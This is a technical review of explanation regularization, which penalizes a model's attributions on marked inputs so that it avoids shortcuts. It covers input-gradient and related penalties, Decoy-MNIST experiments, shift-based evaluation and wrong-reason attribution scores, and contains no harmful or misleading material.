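# Testing explanation-regularized models under distribution shift

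## What explanation regularization is, and why it has to be tested on shifted data

Explanation regularization (ER) is a method of training machine-learning models. In ordinary supervised training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the correct labels for its inputs. In ER, a person also marks which parts of an input should or should not count towards the answer, and the algorithm penalizes the model when an explanation computed from it disagrees with those marks. The marks might cover the lungs on an X-ray or the words that express an opinion in a film review. Researchers have applied ER mostly to image and text classifiers, hoping that a model that uses the right parts of its input will keep working when conditions change. They also call the method explanation-guided learning, or explanatory interactive learning when people correct the model over several rounds.

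ER is meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing which hospital an X-ray came from was enough to predict its label well. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance.) A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sites. The pneumonia network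 trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To find the cause, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that only the prevalence of pneumonia differed between sites. A tenfold difference raised the AUC on new X-rays from the training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

The same weakness appears in much newer systems. Developers train today's language models partly with reward models, which score other models' answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes reward models for text and images that had learned to score from the text alone. This worked on data like the training data but failed on other data. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some reward models reached the same verdicts as people for incorrect reasons, and that supervising their rationales as well as their verdicts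 improved them. Those rationales are reasons the model writes out in words, whereas ER in the strict sense works on scores computed for the parts of the input.

### The training loss

An ER model minimizes the sum of two terms:

L = L_task(f(x), y) + λ · D(A(f, x), r)

Here f is the model, x the input and y the correct label. L_task is the ordinary loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. A(f, x) is an attribution, a score for each pixel, region or token (a word or piece of a word) meant to measure how much it influenced the output. The human guidance is r, D measures how far the attribution departs from it, and λ sets the weight of that departure in the total loss. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses this loss for language models, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) starts from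 the same form for images. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ lets the model lower the total loss by satisfying the guidance and ignoring the labels. People supply guidance only during training, so at test time the model receives only the input.

D is often the squared or absolute difference between the two sets of scores. Joshi and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, which requires only that every marked token score higher than every unmarked one and so tolerates some errors in the marking.

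The guidance can penalize attribution on parts of the input that a person calls irrelevant, or reward attribution on parts that a person calls relevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalizes, because nobody knows in advance how large the scores of relevant parts should be. Most later image studies build on its gradient penalty or compare with it. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds that rewarding the right region may not remove a shortcut's influence, because a model can respond to both the object and a watermark beside it. Whether rewarding one region lowers attribution elsewhere depends on the attribution method. Attention weights sum to one, so any weight moved onto the marked words has to come from the others. Gradients have no fixed total, so a model can raise them in one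 place without lowering them anywhere else.

Guidance also differs in how specific it is. A human rationale marks the words or pixels that justify a single example's label, so someone has to annotate each example by hand. A task-wide list, such as a lexicon of opinion words, applies one rule to the whole training set. It takes little work to make but is less precise, since a word that matters in one sentence may be irrelevant in the next. For decoys, which are shortcuts that researchers insert on purpose, the guidance is usually an exact binary mask over the pixels where they put the decoy.

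### Five kinds of attribution

The *input gradient* is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input value. For an image, it measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Computing it takes about as long as one prediction, so it is fast enough to use in a loss at every training step. But because it only measures the effect of tiny changes, it can miss features the model depends on. For example, if a classifier switches its answer when a corner patch gets darker than some threshold, the gradient is zero at nearly every shade, even though the patch decides every answer.

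*Input times gradient* multiplies that derivative by the input value. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output would respond to a change in the input, and the product as a measure of saliency, meaning how much the input's actual value contributed to the output. In a linear model, the product is the weight times the feature value, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows. Because the score is a product, a pixel with value zero always gets a score of zero, even when the model uses its blackness as evidence.

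*Attention* weights come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a weighted mixture of the tokens around it, and the weights can serve as attributions without extra computation. ER studies commonly take them from the last layer. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) classes this as a local technique because it covers only one layer. By the last layer, each position already holds information from many tokens, and the final weights do not record how it got there.

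*Grad-CAM* applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. It takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map.

*LIME* does not need access to the model's internals. It switches parts of the input on and off, records the predictions, and fits a sparse linear model to them, whose coefficients are the attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups it with methods that approximate the model around one input. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues timed LIME at about 1.5 seconds per digit image and the input gradient at 45 microseconds, so LIME is more useful for checking a trained model than for training one. Such a check uses a held-out attribution, which played no part in the loss,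 rather than the guided attribution, which is part of the loss.

### Four ways to shift the test data

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from the training data in a stated way. ER experiments use several kinds of OOD data, and a good result on one kind does not guarantee a good result on another.

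The cleanest shift is to randomize the decoy, so that it stays in the test images but no longer carries information about the label. A model that uses only the decoy then drops to chance. Ross and colleagues randomized grey patches in the corners of handwritten digits. Dembinsky and colleagues randomized coloured squares, backgrounds and colour casts in a ten-class task, where a randomly assigned decoy matches the label one time in ten.

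A harsher test makes the decoy contradict the label. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets up a two-class task in which a shape feature determines the label and a colour agrees with it with probability p in training and 1 − p at test. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary model's training accuracy climbs towards 99% and its test accuracy falls to 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A predictor restricted to shape stays near 85% on both. This test makes reliance on the decoy very visible, but a model that had overcorrected and learned to associate the colour with the opposite label would also score well. Randomizing the decoy avoids this problem because using it in either direction lowers accuracy.

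Testing on a *new dataset* for the same task, such as another hospital's X-rays or another site's reviews, is closer to what users will encounter. But many things change at once, and the shortcut may still work on the new data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays, following the approach of published systems. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on data from elsewhere. Some of the remaining performance was also suspect, because the models used the patient's position in the frame, a cue that carried over from one dataset to the other. Accuracy at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence about which features a model uses.

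Researchers make an *edited example* by changing one thing in an input, then compare the model's outputs on the two versions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examines a horse classifier that responded to a photographer's copyright tag; *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that roughly one fifth of the horse images carry such a watermark. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the tag was removed, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when the tag was pasted on. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that indicate left and right on an X-ray and found that the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had significantly less effect. These edits leave the correct answer unchanged. Text researchers also make edits that alter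 the meaning, such as changing "big dog" to "small dog", and Joshi and colleagues count a model as consistent only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.

When a test set mixes examples where the shortcut holds with examples where it fails, average accuracy hides the failures. Suppose a watermark agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 test images. A model that uses only the watermark scores 95%. The usual remedy is to group examples by label and shortcut value, which gives four groups for a two-class task with one watermark, and report the lowest accuracy among the groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) measures robustness by this worst-group accuracy, which is 0% for the watermark model. A related training method, Group DRO, minimizes the worst group's loss, but it needs a group label for every training example. Worst-group accuracy also requires enough examples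 in the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that choosing a model and its settings was unreliable when the validation data had too few minority examples.

### A worked example

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show why the shift matters. Let the label y have mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature equals y plus independent noise of variance 0.25, so it predicts y imperfectly. The decoy equals y exactly in training. At test time, the decoy still has variance 1 but is independent of y and of the noise.

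The model predicts a × core + b × decoy. In training its mean squared error is (1 − a − b)² + 0.25a², and ER adds λb². In a linear model the input gradient is the weight itself, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) points out, so this term is a gradient penalty with a mask on the decoy. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

1 − a − b = 0.25a and 1 − a − b = λb.

So b = 0.25a/λ, and substituting this gives a = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25/λ). At test time the decoy is pure noise, so the error is (1 − a)² + 0.25a² + b². If the decoy were equal to −y instead, the error would be (1 − a + b)² + 0.25a².

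| λ | Core weight a | Decoy weight b | Training error | Test error, decoy random | Test error, decoy reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| No decoy use | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the model ignores the core feature because the decoy has no noise. Its training error is zero, and its test error of 2.0 is twice what it would get by always predicting zero. As λ grows, the training error rises from 0 to 0.14 to 0.20, while the test error falls from 2.0 to 0.25 to 0.20. Fresh data from the training distribution would give the same errors as the training column. Anyone who used such data to judge the method or choose λ would conclude that the penalty does harm and set λ to zero.

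Among ordinary models, ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy, but not always. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the two strongly correlated across many models and shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, though more weakly in some cases. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found models whose OOD accuracy rose as their ID accuracy fell, on a set of tissue slides from several hospitals and, to differing extents, on four of five further datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern partly because of the models selected. They also proved that, for linear regression and a sufficiently large shift, adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss. The table above shows the same effect when read from bottom to top.

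The two findings are compatible. A mild shift leaves most predictive features intact, so a better model is better on both ID and shifted data. ER studies with decoys create a more severe shift, because their designers pick a feature that is predictive in training and make it unreliable at test. Dembinsky and colleagues found that stronger shortcuts in image classifiers raised the unguided model's ID accuracy and lowered its accuracy on randomized data. When guidance improved accuracy on the randomized data, ID accuracy often stayed flat or fell. ID accuracy therefore cannot show the benefit of ER against such shortcuts, and a small drop in it may even be a sign that the method worked.

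Choosing λ is difficult in practice. Ross and colleagues warned that validation data with the same misleading feature are a poor guide, and recommended raising λ until the two loss terms are similar in size. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the randomized test itself, so their gains are the best among the values they tried, and a practitioner without shifted data could not count on matching them.

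### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments for ER usually fail to separate three claims: that accuracy under shift rises, that the model relies less on the penalized feature, and that accuracy rises because reliance falls. Reliance here means how much the output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. All three claims hold in the linear example, where the algebra shows how lower reliance raises accuracy, but in a deep network each claim needs its own evidence.

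A model can rely less on a penalized feature without becoming more accurate. The COVID-19 detectors could use markers, arrows, image borders and patient position, so penalizing only the markers would leave the other cues available. The penalized feature may also have carried some useful information.

A drop in the guided attribution is poor evidence that the model relies less on the feature, because training minimized that attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues found that objectives acting directly on the attribution raised the share that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These objectives improved plausibility, the match between an attribution and what a person would mark, far more than they improved behaviour. Held-out attributions are a better check, and changing the feature itself is a more direct one.

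The causal claim is the hardest to establish because a penalty can help for reasons unrelated to the content of the guidance. Suppose we train the linear model with a penalty of λ = 1 on both squared weights, which doesn't require anyone to know which input is the decoy. The training error is 0.15, about the same as before, but the test error still falls from 2.0 to 0.66, roughly three quarters of the improvement that the correct mask achieved. If a study compared the guided model only with an unregularized one, all of the improvement would appear to come from the guidance. The appropriate comparison is a random-mask control, in which the model trains with meaningless guidance in place of the human marks.

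Ferreira and colleagues tested the causal claim on sentiment classifiers that were rewarded for attending to words people had marked. ER improved average performance on unseen reviews, but held-out attributions showed little or no sign that the models relied more on those words. When they forced a model to rely more on the marked words, it performed worse on unseen reviews.

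## Decoy-MNIST: the first test of a gradient penalty

In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested their gradient penalty on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They added a decoy to every image and penalized the network's gradients at the decoy's pixels.

### The penalty

Suppose there are N training examples, each with D input values, and K classes. The model gives class k a probability ŷ_nk on example n. The mask A has one row per example and one column per input value. A_nd is 1 where a person judges value d irrelevant to example n, and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

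L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the cross-entropy, and the last is weight decay, which keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term penalizes the squared rate at which the sum of the log probabilities changes with each masked input value. A row of zeros in A adds nothing to this term, so only some examples need a mask.

Apart from its sign, the sum of log probabilities over all K classes is K times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction. Ross and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as "distance from total uncertainty". The penalty therefore discourages a masked pixel from making the model more or less certain. They found that log probabilities worked better than plain probabilities, and the two-class case suggests why. If p is the probability of the first class, the derivative in the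 penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of p itself is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. At p = 0.99 the first factor has size 0.98 and the second is about 0.01. A network late in training is confident about most of its training examples, so a penalty on plain probabilities would nearly vanish just when the network relied most on the decoy. The log version also vanishes at p = 0.5, where its factor is zero.

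Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs and leave those of relevant inputs alone. It is hard to know how large a relevant gradient should be, and many should be small. For example, when a model is sure that an image shows a 7, brightening one pixel of the stroke should hardly change its prediction. They also argued against deleting the inputs marked as irrelevant, because human masks can be imprecise, and against perturbing them, because each kind of data would need its own sensible perturbations.

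### Grey swatches on digits

Decoy-MNIST adds a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch to a randomly chosen corner of each 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image. In training, the swatch's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the swatch is white (255) for a 0 and dark grey (30) for a 9. At test time the shade is random. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units and about 41,000 parameters. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 for most of their experiments and λ₂ to 0.0001 throughout.

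On plain MNIST, this network reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. With the swatches and no penalty, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When the penalty was applied to the swatch pixels, test accuracy returned to the plain-MNIST level.

The 55% is far above the 10% that a model using only the swatch would get, so the ordinary network must have learned something about the digits as well. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the digits being fairly easy to use and the decoy fairly hard, since the network has to handle four possible swatch positions and ten shades. Both the input gradient and LIME, which played no part in the loss, showed that the ordinary model relied on the swatch. In one example, the swatch led it to mistake a 7 for a 3.

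*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) repeated the test using a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 63.9% across groups and a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. The gradient penalty raised these to 92.2% and 85.4%. The improvement is again very large, though some groups still did noticeably worse than others.

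In this design, higher accuracy is also good evidence of lower reliance on the swatch. The swatch's shade is random at test, so a model that still relied heavily on it would make mistakes that the plain-MNIST network does not. It is less certain that the content of the mask caused the improvement. The 2017 comparison had three conditions: decoys without a penalty, decoys with a correct mask, and plain digits. It did not include a random mask or a mask of all ones, which would penalize every gradient equally. Ross and colleagues noted that a uniform gradient penalty can improve generalization, as Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun had shown in 1992.

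Weight decay complicates the question further. When Ghitu and colleagues varied only the share of training images that had masks, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay hardly changed. When they changed the weight decay, the accuracy of the older methods dropped quickly. They suspect that in many earlier studies weight decay did more than the masks to keep models off the shortcut, or at least that the masks would not have worked without it. Weight decay cannot explain all of the 2017 result, because the model that scored 55% had the same weight decay as the one that recovered. Stronger weight decay with no mask might have closed part of the gap, as the uninformed penalty did in the linear example, but the three conditions don't show how much.

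### Switching between two rules

The same paper used a toy dataset to test whether a mask can control which of two valid rules a network learns. Each image is a 5 by 5 grid of pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corners share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ from each other. In class 2, neither condition holds. Either rule alone gives perfect accuracy, but with ordinary training the network learned the corner rule on every restart.

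Penalizing gradients in the corners made the network use the top row instead. It switched gradually as Ross and colleagues raised λ₁ or added masked examples. The large gradients moved from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules. A penalty that is too weak can therefore leave a shortcut partly in use. The switch required masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

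The evidence for the switch is the guided attribution itself, measured on 1,000 new images that satisfied both rules or neither. Images that satisfied only one rule would have tested the switch more directly, because the two rules predict different classes for them.

The network also needed less data when the mask penalized every pixel except the corners. It reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Penalizing only the corners had the opposite effect when data were scarce. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because the four corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 24 ways.

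### Flowers and tumours

The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, is a table of numbers. Each of its 100 examples combines four measurements of an iris flower, which serve as the decoy, with 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset. The species of flower is matched to the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, an ordinary network's test accuracy averaged 92%, but only 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test examples. Averaging over many splits was necessary because each mistake on a test set of about 33 examples changes the accuracy by three percentage points.

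With the flower columns masked in training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring reliance, since it compares one model's performance on the same examples with and without the feature. The dataset also shows that held-out attributions can miss a feature the model relies on. For the ordinary model, LIME picked out only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even though the 11-point drop shows that the flower measurements mattered a great deal. The gradients did pick out the flower measurements. Ross and colleagues thought this might be an unusually bad case for LIME, which works best when it can switch a few meaningful parts of the input on and off.

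### Setting λ without shifted data

Tuning λ₁ on validation data with the same swatches would favour no penalty at all, so Ross and colleagues set it by matching the sizes of the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty. Test accuracy was highest in the range where the two terms started out similar in size, and setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. When λ₁ was far above that range, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

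The rule adapts to the scale of the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient is 255 times smaller and its square about 65,000 times smaller, so the same λ₁ gives a far weaker penalty. Comparing the sizes of the terms corrects for this, whereas copying the value 1,000 from the paper would not. But the rule does not measure how much the network relies on the decoy, and the network may still be using it when the terms are equal. Ross and colleagues needed a test set with random swatches to confirm that the rule had worked.

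Other ways of removing shortcuts have the same difficulty. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024), a study of language models, points out that even methods that train without shortcut labels tend to need OOD data for tuning, and perform considerably worse without it. Delzer and Bender deliberately left the shortcut in their validation data. They note that earlier evaluations often tuned on validation sets with many examples from the rare groups, which made the methods look more robust than they would be in practice. Matching loss sizes at least avoids the need for OOD tuning data, and requires one inspection of the training loss.

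### Find-another-explanation

Writing a mask requires knowing what the model should ignore. For cases where nobody knows, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation. It trains an ordinary model, computes the model's input gradients on the whole training set, and marks every input value whose gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one. The fraction was often 0.67, which typically marked 2–5% of the values. The procedure then trains a second model with a penalty on the gradients at those values, adds the values with the second model's largest gradients to the mask, and trains a third model. This continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons for its predictions.

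On the toy images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had no useful feature left, so its predictions were guesses. On Iris-Cancer, later models had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than the first. On Decoy-MNIST, one extra round recovered the plain-MNIST accuracy, and in the following rounds the gradients concentrated increasingly on the digits' strokes, but by the last round some models had started to use the swatches again. On a fourth dataset, newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable.

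The model probably returns to the swatches because the mask grows with every round. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, explains that the mask can eventually cover every input feature, at which point the penalty is uniform and no longer steers the model away from any of them. This can happen in the first round. For example, one class might lie where two features are both positive and the other where both are negative. Either feature alone separates the classes, but a network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both, so the first mask covers both features and the search ends.

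Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, avoided this by training several models together and penalizing them when their gradients pointed in similar directions. The method recovered the separate rules in small synthetic problems, but on images the models could easily satisfy the penalty without learning different rules. Two models could, for example, use alternate pixels of the same object and have quite different gradients. The problem is still open for harder tasks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that finds the neglected feature in a simple test combining digits with photographs but becomes ineffective on more complex tests.

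Find-another-explanation also requires human knowledge, because someone has to choose among the finished models. On Decoy-MNIST, the randomized test set made that choice easy.

### Why Decoy-MNIST is an easy case

In Decoy-MNIST, the researchers knew what the shortcut was and that it was the only one. The COVID-19 detectors in the previous section could use several shortcuts, and Ghitu and colleagues caution that a model discouraged from using some may rely more on the others.

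The swatch also occupies only a few pixels in a corner, away from most of the digit, and the mask fits it exactly, so the penalty removes almost no useful information. (Later versions of the dataset use colour or cover half of the image.) Masks drawn by people will be less accurate. Ghitu and colleagues tested four kinds of mask error on their own stricter penalty, which also keeps the gradients small when the masked pixels change slightly. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed parts of the digit, while masks that were too small did little. Decoy-MNIST shows that a gradient penalty can work, but with an exact mask, a developer could solve this problem more simply by filling the masked pixels with random shades during training.

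Network size matters because, as described earlier, input gradients can be near zero even for a feature that decides the answer. The penalty acts only at the ten swatch shades in the training images, so a sufficiently flexible network could change its answer between those shades and still use the swatch to identify the digit. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves more generally that any two-class model has a counterpart that predicts the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients everywhere outside a tiny region around the decision boundary. The recovery in test accuracy shows that the 2017 network did not learn such a solution. Larger networks can more easily represent one, and in tests by Ghitu and colleagues the stricter penalty beat the plain gradient penalty by as much as 40% in worst-group accuracy in some cases, including a network with three layers.

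## Six methods on decoy images, checked with other attribution methods

Ross and colleagues compared one penalty with no penalty, using only correct masks. In their 2022 typology, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same small network on decoy images with each of six guidance methods. They then examined each trained network with attribution methods not used in its training, and repeated the training with masks that marked an irrelevant patch of the image.

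### What each method does

*RRR* ("right for the right reasons") is Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which shrinks the input gradients at the swatch pixels.

*RRR-G* uses the same mask but penalizes the Grad-CAM heat map, so it acts on the features of the last convolutional layer rather than on single pixels.

*RBR* ("right for better reasons") multiplies the input gradient by an influence function, which estimates how altering part of a training example would change the trained model. It penalizes this product at the swatch pixels.

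*CDEP* (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) splits the network's output, layer by layer, into a part from the marked region and a part from everything else. It penalizes the part from the marked region.

*HINT* (human importance-aware network tuning) rewards the network for using the right region. The mask marks the object, and the loss is the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the mask.

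*Counterexamples* (CE) add training data and do not change the loss. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed making them by copying a training example, keeping its label, and changing the parts a person marked as irrelevant.

CE is not strictly ER, because no attribution enters the loss. It is close to simply filling the masked pixels with random shades, so comparing it with the penalties shows whether they achieve anything that editing the data would not. Friedrich and colleagues filled the swatches with random values. Teso and Kersting also allowed copying the marked part from another example of the same class, but that would not help here because all training images of a class have swatches of the same shade.

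### Accuracy on digits and clothing

The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Friedrich and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data), with a mask for every image, and averaged each result over five runs. Besides Decoy-MNIST, they used Decoy-FMNIST, which puts the same swatches on small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of fashion item.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST test accuracy (%) | Decoy-FMNIST test accuracy (%) |
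|---|---|---|
| No decoys in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| Decoys, unregularized | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 |
| CE | 98.9 | 87.7 |

On the digits, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy, and RRR matched the network that never saw decoys. The methods differed much more on the clothing images. RRR again matched the decoy-free network, and RBR and CE came within two points of it, but RRR-G recovered only about two thirds of the loss and CDEP about three fifths. Those two also reached only about 90% accuracy on their own training images, compared with 98.7% for the decoy-free network. Their penalties seem to have made the clothes themselves harder to learn, as well as discouraging use of the swatch.

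HINT did not help on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a reward for the right region is not enough to overcome the decoy, but in their own tests HINT gained 21 points when the masks covered only half of that region, which does not fit this explanation. The reward may instead have been hard to tune. HINT was among the methods whose training sometimes collapsed, and its λ was 1,000 for the digits but 0.1 for the clothes.

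Friedrich and colleagues chose every λ from a range of 0.01 to one million, based on accuracy on the randomized test images. Their results are therefore best cases, like the gains that Dembinsky and colleagues reported. RRR was the least sensitive to the choice of λ.

### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy cannot show which pixels a network uses, so Friedrich and colleagues also defined a wrong-reason (WR) score. It takes an attribution map, sets the negative values to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as active if its value exceeds a threshold, for which they suggest the average over all maps in the test set. The score is the share of masked pixels that are active:

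WR = Σ_d b_d M_d / Σ_d M_d

Here M_d is 1 for a pixel in the swatch and b_d is 1 for an active pixel. If 6 of the swatch's 16 pixels are active, the score is 37.5%. The results are averages over the test images that contain a swatch.

| Training | Digits: input gradient | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Clothing: input gradient | Clothing: Grad-CAM | Clothing: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
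| Unregularized | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| CE | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The RRR network's input gradients, its guided attribution, show no reliance on the swatch. The held-out attributions also improved, but much less. On the digits, the LIME score fell from 59.8 to 32.1 and the Grad-CAM score from 38.7 to 13.3. RRR-G likewise improved on both kinds of attribution, but much more on Grad-CAM, which guided it, than on the held-out input gradient.

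A low score on the guided attribution also does not mean that the network is accurate. On the clothing images, RRR-G had a Grad-CAM score of 4.6 and RRR had 24.2, but RRR's test accuracy was 11 percentage points higher.

### Leftover reliance, or noise in the check?

The remaining 32.1 and 13.3 have two possible explanations. The network may still use the swatch in a way that its input gradients don't capture, a risk described in the previous sections. Or LIME and Grad-CAM may highlight the swatch whether or not the network uses it.

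A network trained without decoys would help to distinguish between these explanations. If it scored about 32 on LIME when shown images with swatches, RRR's remaining score would not be evidence of a learned shortcut. Leftover reliance would be more likely if the network scored near zero. Friedrich and colleagues trained such a network and reported its accuracy, but not its WR score, which is also missing from their follow-up paper.

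The score's definition gives some reason to expect a baseline well above zero. In an attribution map of pure noise, each pixel's value might come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Setting the negative values to zero would give a mean of 0.40 times the original standard deviation, and 34.5% of the pixels would lie above that mean. Every region would then have an expected WR score of about 34.5, whether or not it contained a swatch. Real LIME maps have more structure than noise, so 34.5 is not an estimate of the missing baseline. But a score of around 30 is not in itself evidence that a network relies on the swatch.

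Grad-CAM is also too coarse for such a small decoy. With the usual 2 by 2 pooling, each value in this network's last convolutional layer depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. The value for a corner therefore covers a quarter of the image, including part of the digit, so a high value there may come from the digit rather than the decoy.

Grad-CAM can highlight regions that cannot affect a network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, permanently set some of an image classifier's weights to zero so that it could not use the bottom 24% of the image. They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, where each picture had one animal in the bottom strip and another above it. The strip still accounted for about 22% of the Grad-CAM map, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of squared values). This happens because Grad-CAM gives each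 feature map a single weight for the whole image, so if a filter matters in one place, Grad-CAM highlights it wherever it is active. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each location separately, highlighted nothing in the strip. In decoy images, a bright swatch in a corner could activate such filters, and Grad-CAM would then highlight the swatch even if the later layers ignored those filters in the corners.

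On images, LIME works with segments rather than single pixels. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, found that the regions it selects vary strongly with how the image is divided. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that nearly all of LIME's samples have about half of the segments switched off. When there are many segments, the model's predictions on these samples vary little, and the explanation becomes confused.

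False alarms of this kind also occur with gradient-based attributions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) first tested whether their models used a decoy by adding it to images and counting how often the prediction switched to the decoy's class. They then compared the attribution maps of models that used the decoy with those of models that did not, on the same images. The maps sometimes highlighted the decoy even for models that did not use it. The WR results do not include a comparison of this kind.

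Some of the WR results also suggest noise. On the digits, HINT's Grad-CAM score rose to 46.8, above that of the unregularized network, and its LIME score was still 53.8. Yet HINT classified 96.6% of the test images correctly, which would hardly be possible if it used the random swatches nearly as much as the unregularized network did.

The CE network is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. It was trained without attributions, on the original images plus a copy of each with a random swatch. If RRR had only shifted the network's reliance on the swatches into a form that input gradients miss, the CE network should have had lower Grad-CAM and LIME scores than RRR. On the digits, its scores were slightly higher, at 14.7 for Grad-CAM and 36.9 for LIME. The comparison is imperfect because the CE network may still have relied a little on the swatches in the original images.

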